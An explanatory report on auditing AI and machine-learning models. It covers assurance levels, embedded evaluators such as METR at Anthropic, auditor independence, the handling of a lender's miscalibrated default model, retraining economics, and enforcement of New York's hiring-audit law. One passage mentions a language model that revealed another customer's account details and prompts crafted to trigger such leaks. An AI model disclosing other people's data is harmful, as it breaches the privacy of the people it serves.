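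At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company's staff say. At AAL-2 the auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases conclusions on direct evidence, for example by rerunning some of the company's internal tests. The auditor also checks that the model examined is the one deployed. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

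Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so developers can adopt it now. It is also relatively cheap, at very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. But an AAL-1 audit covers one system, so it provides little evidence about a company that runs many. They therefore want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more. One possible definition of this group is companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time.

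AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so their recommendations reflect what is practical as well as what the risks might justify. Some of these researchers work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would presumably gain from wider demand for them.

The most useful part of the scheme seems to be its description of what each level can miss. A single number may describe an actual audit poorly, since an auditor could have unusually deep access but only for a few weeks. Reports should give the access and duration as well as the level.

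### Embedded evaluators

Deep access can make an auditor depend on the company that grants it. This became a public dispute in September 2026, after Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models and wanted outsiders to be able to verify that they had. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for other companies.

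Anthropic had begun giving METR this access by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic argued that outsiders need to see material it can't publish, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

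Critics had attacked the arrangement before it began. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are no more useful to them than none. The difficulty for auditors is to talk with staff at length without becoming their colleagues. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for people moving between AI companies and audit roles.

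Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to METR in particular. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the strongest because it applies to any evaluator a company invites. It also exposes the weakness in the comparison with banking, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

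Amodei's answer to this may be legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among the principles for a possible law on frontier AI.

The other objection is to redaction. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company that reserves any right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter.

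The first results give some support to each side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

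METR also published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold, so being embedded did not stop it from disagreeing publicly on an important point. One disagreement doesn't rule out capture, which would more likely show in what evaluators never investigate. The redactions are the more immediate problem. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right one. They have to trust METR, which makes its independence more important than if the evidence were public. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself, which would help without giving secrets to competitors.

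### The White House accord and standards for auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei and senior figures from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies are to adopt "robust internal controls", bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

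Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, an audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' work.

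Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from rules that favour accredited assessors. This is a reason to be careful about her remedy, but the gap she points out still matters. Accreditation might also exclude small research groups that are better at testing models than at reviewing paperwork. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

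Some standards for auditors exist. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI, so the lender could hold one and still have a 1.9-point gap in the south. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. Its independence requirements include a ban on payment that depends on the results. Desai also mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter.

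Brundage and colleagues go further and propose rules borrowed from financial auditing. An audit firm should not depend heavily on revenue from one client, and it should keep its consulting separate from its audits. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company, and other team members should disclose any they hold. They would not exclude everyone with equity, because so many frontier AI experts own some that a ban could leave too few qualified auditors.

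The lender's regulator could not use any of these standards to determine whether a particular auditor can test a claim about default rates. It could learn more by asking who pays the auditor's firm, what share of the firm's income that payment makes up, whether the firm helped build the model, and whether another statistician could reproduce the finding from the same records.

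## Deciding whether to keep, adjust, retrain or withdraw the model

The auditor found that the model predicted a default rate of 3.5% in the lender's southern region, while the actual rate was 5.4%. The auditor could not determine the cause because the lender refused access to the training data. Several causes could explain the gap, and each needs a different remedy, so the lender has to diagnose the cause before it changes anything.

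| Cause | Evidence for it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Broken input data | Correcting the inputs and rescoring old applications closes most of the gap | Repair the data |
| Scores too high or too low overall | Actual defaults differ from predicted ones by a similar ratio at every score | Recalibrate |
| Changed relation between features and outcome | The ratio varies widely between scores, or the model ranks borrowers worse than before | Retrain |
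| Bad update | The previous version predicts the same loans better | Roll back |
| Wrong target | The model predicts its target well, but the target does not match the purpose | Redesign |
| Harm that nobody can bound | No affordable test could show that serious harm is rare enough | Restrict or withdraw |

The lender can also keep the model as it is. In half a year, the south had 114 more defaults than the model predicted, and keeping the model may be reasonable if a fix would cost more than those extra defaults did. The lender would then have to withdraw its claim to the regulator, because the claim is false.

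Checking the data and the version history first makes sense, since this may take only days. If the lender retrains on faulty data, the new model learns the fault and may go wrong again when somebody repairs the data.

### Broken data or different customers

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If recorded listening time falls because subscribers are listening less, more of them will cancel, and the model may need recalibration or retraining. But the recorded inputs can look the same when a failed join (the step that combines two data tables) has replaced some listening times with zero. Those subscribers are as loyal as before, and the join needs to be repaired.

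A wrong guess about the cause also makes estimates of the model's performance less accurate. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of cancellations it catches. A method that assumes the subscribers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 after a failed join. A method that assumes a data fault was off by 0.05 after a failed join, but by 0.41 when the subscribers had changed.

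The paper's own method uses records from the data pipeline, such as which joins failed, to reproduce the fault on older cases with known outcomes. It reweights those cases to resemble current customers, then runs the model with and without one fault to find the gain from repairing it.

They tried this on twelve weeks of subscriber data with five planted faults. In week 6, a join had failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed list of payment codes mattered more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a data fault is therefore a poor guide to which repair should come first. However, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 that the planted faults had not caused, and most of the experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault.

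The lender could run a simpler version of this test. Suppose a failed join deleted the records of many southern applicants' existing debts and the software filled the gaps with zeros, so these applicants look safer than they are. The lender looks up the missing debts and rescores the 6,000 loans. If the average predicted risk rises from 3.5% to 5.2%, the missing debts account for 1.7 of the 1.9 points, and the lender should repair the join and keep the model unchanged.

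Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found a data extraction fault while investigating a drop in a model's accuracy. The model predicted unplanned hospital readmissions, and they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of patients at the second hospital. Their method tests which variables could explain such a drop, and the most likely explanation was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, changes in the patient mix no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

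### Recalibrating or retraining

If the data are sound, the lender has to find out whether the relation between features and defaults has changed. Singh and colleagues first split the rise in error into two parts. In the earlier example, the overall error rate rose from 6% to 9% because fewer applicants had long credit histories. Suppose the error rate for the 40% with short histories also rises, from 15% to 20%. The overall rate is then 11%, so 3 points of the 5-point rise come from the change in the mix of applicants and 2 from the changed relation.

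The lender can compare predicted and actual defaults on the southern loans at different levels of predicted risk. The table shows two invented patterns, each adding up to the auditor's totals.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults if all scores are too low | Actual defaults if the relation has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 2,000 | 24 | 37 | 90 |
| 2% to 5% | 2,500 | 90 | 139 | 138 |
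| 5% to 8% | 1,500 | 96 | 148 | 96 |
| Total | 6,000 | 210 | 324 | 324 |

In the fourth column, defaults are about one and a half times the prediction at every level. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, so the lender can *recalibrate* it, which means adjusting the scores without changing the model. Multiplying the odds of default for every southern applicant by about 1.57 would bring the average prediction close to the actual default rate.

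Recalibration still changes who gets a loan. A southern applicant with an old score of 5.5% would now score 8.4%, above the 8% threshold. The lender would reject nearly everyone in the 5% to 8% row, or almost a quarter of the southerners it used to approve. A claim that approval rates are equal between regions could then become false. Adjusting scores separately for one region may also raise legal questions, since region can be a proxy for race.

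In the last column, the predictions are accurate for the borrowers the model rates riskiest, but those it rates safest default almost four times as often as predicted. Multiplying all the odds by the same number would not fix this, so the lender needs to retrain the model and perhaps add a feature that captures whatever has changed. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a way to narrow the search for what has changed by looking for the smallest set of features whose effects on the prediction must change for the old model to recover its performance on the new data.

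### Rolling back, restricting and withdrawing

If the trouble began with version 4 of the model, the lender can score the same southern loans with version 3. If version 3 predicts 5.2%, the update is probably at fault, and the lender can return to version 3 while it investigates. A rollback is often the fastest remedy, but it works only if the lender has kept the old model with its threshold and data processing, and if that model suits current applicants. A firm that rents a language model may be unable to roll back, because the provider may have retired the old version.

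Restricting a model means using it only where the evidence supports it. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting changes in data, recommends monitoring each data source separately. Where one source differs from the rest, it suggests local recalibration or further training, and restricting deployment if the model does not perform well enough on that source's data. The lender could apply this by sending southern applications to loan officers until it finds the cause.

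Withdrawal is appropriate when the possible harm is serious and nobody can put an acceptable limit on it. In the earlier case, a language model once revealed another customer's account details. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications, the lender would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a single leak, and those tests would not cover prompts designed to cause a leak. Removing the model's access to other customers' records would be better, because it limits the harm whatever the model does. If the lender can't do that, it should stop using the model for this task.

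The lender should also work out what would replace the model. Reading 10,000 bank statements a month by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, which is the work of about 16 full-time underwriters. The lender would need to measure their errors too.

### A wrong target

Some models predict exactly what their developers trained them to predict and still do harm. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions,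 compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs as a proxy for health needs, and it predicted them well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower costs to unequal access to care, how the health system treats Black patients, and how much Black patients trust it.

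An audit that only compared predicted and actual costs would have passed this algorithm. Retraining on new cost data alone would not have helped, because the new records would contain the same inequality. Obermeyer and colleagues in effect tested this by training a new cost model on the hospital's own patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of that model's highest-risk group, compared with 26.7% for a model trained in the same way to predict active chronic conditions.

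Changing the target had little downside in other respects. The patients whom the second model ranked highest accounted for a smaller share of all costs than those whom the cost model ranked highest (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but a larger share of chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%).

Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors made the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If enrolment had depended only on the algorithm's score, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

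A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the problem, and no health system put the swap into practice.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the gap. The comparison used past data, so it does not show how patients fared under the new version.

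The lender should ask the same question about its own target, which is default within a year. If many southern borrowers default in the second year, the model could fully meet its claim and still lead the lender to approve loans that lose money.

### What retraining costs

Even when retraining is the right remedy, it may not be worth the money. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat it as a choice between two costs, one for errors and one for retraining. If an error costs *e*, the model makes *N* predictions a month and each retraining costs *c*, then

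total cost = *eN* × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the monthly error rates), where α = *c*/(*eN*).

Suppose the lender trains its own model to read bank statements instead of renting one. It reads 10,000 statements a month, and a misreading costs €50 on average. Retraining costs €300,000, including new labels, testing and a fresh audit. Then α = 300,000 / (50 × 10,000) = 0.6, so retraining costs as much as misreading 6,000 statements, or 60% of a month's total.

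Regol and colleagues prove a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over *T* months. Let *L* be the most that one extra month of newer training data can change the error rate. If the lender has already planned *r* retrainings, one more can give it a model at most *T* − *r* months newer, for at most *T* − *r* months. It can therefore save at most *L*(*T* − *r*)², measured in the same units as α. Once that is less than α, another retraining can't pay for itself. Rearranging gives

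number of worthwhile retrainings ≤ *T* − √(α/*L*).

If a month's newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.002 (0.2 percentage points), √(0.6/0.002) is 17.3 and the limit on retrains over 12 months is negative, so the lender should not retrain during the year. If the change is at most 0.02, √(0.6/0.02) is 5.5 and the limit is 6.5, so the lender should retrain at most six times.

Six retrainings is an upper limit, not a recommendation. The proof allows for a model that is both much newer and in use for nearly the whole year, but the lender has to wait for newer data, so no model can be both. A direct calculation shows that only one retraining could pay for itself, even on the most favourable assumptions. Retraining once, in month 6, lowers the error rate by at most 12 points for seven months, which saves up to €420,000 and costs €300,000. The best schedule with two retrainings, for example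 in months 4 and 8, saves up to €560,000 but costs €600,000.

The formula is most useful for ruling out retraining altogether, if the lender has a good estimate of *L*. Regol and colleagues used the largest change they had observed, which future changes could exceed. On one synthetic data set, their formula ruled out retraining only for α above 0.96, although the best possible schedule included no retraining above about 0.5.

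The calculation also weights all errors equally. For a loan model, approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid have very different costs, so the lender would need to weight them separately.

### Why a drift alarm is a poor trigger

Many firms retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever software detects drift. Input drift is not a measure of harm, and Leest and colleagues note that it correlates only weakly with lost performance. A drift alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so a firm that retrains automatically may train its new model on the output of a broken join.

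Even an alarm based on actual errors can lead to pointless retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the model's errors on new sales data will rise and may set off the alarm, but retraining would hardly improve the answers customers receive. An alarm also doesn't reflect the cost of retraining.

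Their alternative, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), estimates the cost of keeping the old model. It gives more weight to the model's recent errors on cases similar to those the model now has to predict, then subtracts the errors the model would have made on such cases in its original training data. The main version retrains when this cost passes a threshold, and another retrains at fixed intervals. Both choose their settings from past data to minimise the combined cost.

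Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested these rules against two drift detectors. ADWIN compares older and newer stretches of data, and DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises. The table gives each rule's average extra cost over the best possible schedule, which only someone who knew the future could choose.

| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA with a threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
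| Calendar, with the interval chosen by CARA | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Drift alarm (DDM) | 157% | 100% | 57% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

On electricity prices, never retraining was much cheaper than retraining whenever either alarm went off. Retraining on a fixed schedule did best on flight delays, so this approach can work well if someone chooses the interval based on past costs.

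CARA saved money mainly by retraining less, and its predictions were often worse. When predicting electricity prices, it retrained between two and three times on average and was right 68% of the time, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and was right 72% of the time. The comparison also favours CARA because it measures the cost of an old model with the same formula that CARA minimises.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

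CARA evaluates the old model on current data, whereas Regol and colleagues forecast how both the old model and a retrained one would perform in future months. They record how a handful of past models performed on later data, then fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and how much the inputs have recently changed. The method then predicts the total cost of retraining now and of waiting. To allow for uncertainty, it compares a pessimistic estimate of each total (the 95th percentile) and retrains if the estimate for retraining is lower.

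They tested the method on seven data sets, with retraining costs that ranged from zero to so high that retraining was never worthwhile. The method had the lowest overall cost on six, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh, which concerned flight delays. The advantage was large for recognising animals in photographs (3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for the best possible schedule) but negligible on several other data sets, such as the one for detecting fake reviews (0.1293 compared with 0.1294).

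The electricity data show how the methods respond to the price of retraining. Each test covered eight periods.

| Method | Retrainings when α = 0.1 | Total cost when α = 0.1 | Retrainings when α = 0.9 | Total cost when α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN at 5%) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA with a threshold | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
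| Best possible schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The drift alarm triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices, which was too few at the lower price and too many at the higher one. The forecasting method retrained more often at the lower price, but still less than half as often as it should have.

A lender can only estimate α roughly. Regol and colleagues tested wrong values on one data set, and the total cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate was far off.

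### Learning when to retrain from delayed labels

Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices. After every 200 flights, it uses measures of drift and performance to choose whether to update a model that predicts late arrivals. Its reward increases when performance improves and is reduced for each update and for the computing time used.

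The bandit updated the model after 1.6% of batches and reached an average F1 score of 0.21. A calendar rule updated after 9.9% of batches and scored 0.17, and a drift alarm updated after 11.5% and scored 0.15. The bandit also beat a calendar rule that updated about as rarely, so the timing of its updates may have helped. When the labels arrived ten batches late, the bandit made one fewer update on average and its score did not fall.

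These results are weak evidence about prediction because the underlying model was hardly better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy was 0.506 with the bandit and 0.509 with the more frequent calendar rule, compared with 0.5 for guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late gives an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any policy achieved. A fair conclusion is that the bandit saved updates without obviously making predictions worse.

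The drift alarm setting that Valli V and Ji chose for flight data did not work reliably on electricity data. When they rewarded the bandit for accuracy instead of F1, it made 169 updates instead of 8, and its F1 score was lower. Automated retraining should therefore reward the measure that the audit claim uses.

None of these methods suits the lender's default model well. Its labels take a year to arrive, so the bandit experiment, with its ten-batch delay, is a poor guide, and the lender may not have enough past models to forecast from. A yearly review is probably the best choice, though a drift alarm would be a reason to look for the cause sooner. At each review, the lender can train a candidate model, measure how much better it predicts recent loans, and compare the resulting saving with the cost of switching.

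### Checking that the fix worked

Fixing a deployed model creates a new one, which the lender should test before relying on it. It should first run the old and new versions on the same cases, excluding any used to make the fix. If the lender recalibrates its southern scores on loans from January to June 2025, the recalibration itself will bring the average error on those loans close to zero. It should therefore test the new scores on loans from July to September 2025, whose first-year outcomes are known by October 2026.

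The south has about 3,000 such loans, of which the recalibrated model would have approved about 2,300. With a default rate of about 4%, the 90% margin of error is 0.7 percentage points, so the measured gap has to be under about 0.3 points to show that the true gap is within the one-point tolerance. The lender has outcomes for everyone the new version would approve, because recalibration only makes approval stricter in the south. If a fix approved people the old version had rejected, this test could not cover them, because the lender would have no outcomes for them.

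A retrained model can make fewer errors overall but more errors for some groups. Suppose the lender retrains its bank-statement model and an underwriter checks both versions on 864 self-employed applicants and 864 others. The error rate falls from 9.5% to 7% for the others but rises from 20% to 24% for the self-employed. Because the self-employed are 5% of applicants, the overall error rate still falls from 10% to 7.9%. Among the self-employed, the new version corrects 40 of the old version's errors and makes 74 new ones. By McNemar's test, that difference is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

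Singh and colleagues found this effect in a model that predicted who had public health insurance. They trained it on census data from Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its AUC was 0.69. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUC to 0.73, but in one subgroup that it harmed, the AUC was only 0.42 (interval 0.25 to 0.59), worse than guessing. An update limited to the affected subgroup and to demographic variables reached 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup (interval 0.47 to 0.84). The subgroup estimates are very uncertain, and the overall difference between the two updates is small. A targeted fix is still sensible because it exposes fewer people to new errors.

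A retrained model can also do worse than the old one on the population the old one served. *TRACE* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the relation between features and outcomes has not changed, for example when a hospital retrains a model on patients from a new site. The paper splits the change in error into parts, including how far the new data differ from the old and how much the model changed, and combines these two into a score for deciding whether to release the new version. The lender's comparison should therefore include the types of applicants the old model served, as long as people like them still apply.

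The next step is to release the new version gradually. The lender can first have it score every application while the old version still makes the decisions. It can then let the new version handle 5% of applications, and more if nothing goes wrong. If a new bank-statement model unexpectedly misread 20% of statements instead of 10%, it would make about 50 extra errors in the 500 statements it handled in a month at 5%, compared with 1,000 extra errors after a full release. An underwriter who checked 200 of those 500 statements would almost certainly notice. The lender should decide beforehand what result would make it stop the release, and use a statistical test that allows for repeated checks.

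Gradual release is less useful for the default model. The lender would see changes in approval rates at once and missed payments within months, but would have to wait a year for the outcome its claim is about.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the original audit on fresh data, with the same claim, measure and tolerance. A lender that chose a new measure after the fix could pass without solving the problem. If the lender retrained the model for everyone, the auditor has to test all six regions again, including the five that passed. If it only recalibrated the southern scores, the predictions for the other five have not changed, so the new audit can concentrate on the south. The auditor could complete this test in July 2028 for loans that the new version approves between January and June 2027.

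## Whether audited organisations act on findings

The auditor can tell the lender that its model fails in the south and offer to repeat the test after a repair, but usually can't force the lender to make one. Whether the lender does so depends largely on who else learns of the finding and what consequences the lender would face for ignoring it.

### Naming companies in public

The best-known evidence that publicity can lead to repairs comes from face analysis. The Gender Shades audit measured how accurately commercial software identified the gender of people in photographs, and named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii as the companies it had tested. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software on the same benchmark in August 2018, and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

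Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed much worse overall than those three. Amazon's software had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, while the rates for Kairos were 6.60% and 22.50%.

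This is good evidence that the named companies' software improved on the benchmark, but weaker evidence that being named caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier measurement, so nobody can tell how fast they were improving without the publicity. Suppose a named company's error rate falls from 35% to 10% while an unnamed company's falls from 45% to 30%. The named company has improved by 25 points, but that is only 10 more than the unnamed company. The study also covers just five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Because the named companies knew which benchmark had exposed their errors, they may have improved more on it than on other photographs.

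Even so, publicity probably helped. All three companies updated their software soon after the audit, and the largest gains were for the group that the criticism focused on. Conditions were also favourable, because the auditors could publish without the companies' permission, the companies controlled their own models, and someone later repeated the measurements.

### What New York's employers published

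New York's Local Law 144 also relies on publicity, but it requires employers themselves to post their hiring tools' impact ratios every year. They need not act on the ratios. The hope was that job seekers would avoid biased tools and that employers would then demand better ones.

Few employers published an audit or the required notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

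The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to cover it, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That employer changed its behaviour because of the duty to audit, not because of an audit's result.

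In a fuller count, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations by early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires a new audit for each year of use. Some of the other employers may have dropped their tools or posted the new report where the researchers couldn't find it.

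A second report doesn't necessarily show whether anyone fixed a problem. If a ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor may have repaired the model, or the applicants may have been different. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, some replaced the old report at the same web address, and reports lacked version numbers.

### Why an employer might stay silent

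Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though they couldn't find out why.

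Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' result, because the reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. Employers evidently publish some unfavourable results, but neither study can show what the unpublished audits contained.

Staying silent can cost an employer less than publishing a bad audit result. At $1,500 a day, the most it would pay for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If it thinks the city has a 2% chance of catching it (an invented figure), the expected fine is at most about $11,000 a year. A published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law thus gives employers a reason to hide a bad result, or to avoid an audit if they suspect one.

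The finding may also reach a company with little power to act on it. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the data and control the model, but the law places duties only on the employer. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, quote an auditor who said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to complying with the law. An employer can stop using a tool or change its cut-off score, but it can't retrain a vendor's model.

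Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief. Clients first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Another said that some clients who had shared little data gave full access once early results showed a problem. Several auditors also offered help with reducing bias, which was often more profitable than the audit. These accounts suggest that findings change what some firms do in private. But they come from people who sell audits and follow-up work, and nobody retested the tools.

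### Who checked the employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its then commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

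In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and found its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the agency that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

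The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 companies were known to have published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

The Comptroller's review was itself an audit of the city agency. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out bias audits under the law, report that the agency accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, examine bias audits more closely and monitor whether employers repeat them each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The agency said there was no evidence of widespread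 non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had hardly looked for any. It also had not checked whether companies fixed the problems after its rare enforcement actions.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. These changes show greater capacity to enforce but are not yet evidence of penalties under Local Law 144, and several of the agency's early initiatives concern prices and subscriptions.

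The Comptroller made recommendations in 2023 on how New York City's government should use AI, and a follow-up three years later found that the city had only partially implemented them (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). This gives some reason for caution about whether the city will act on audit findings. The follow-up did make the delay public, which does not happen after most bias audits.

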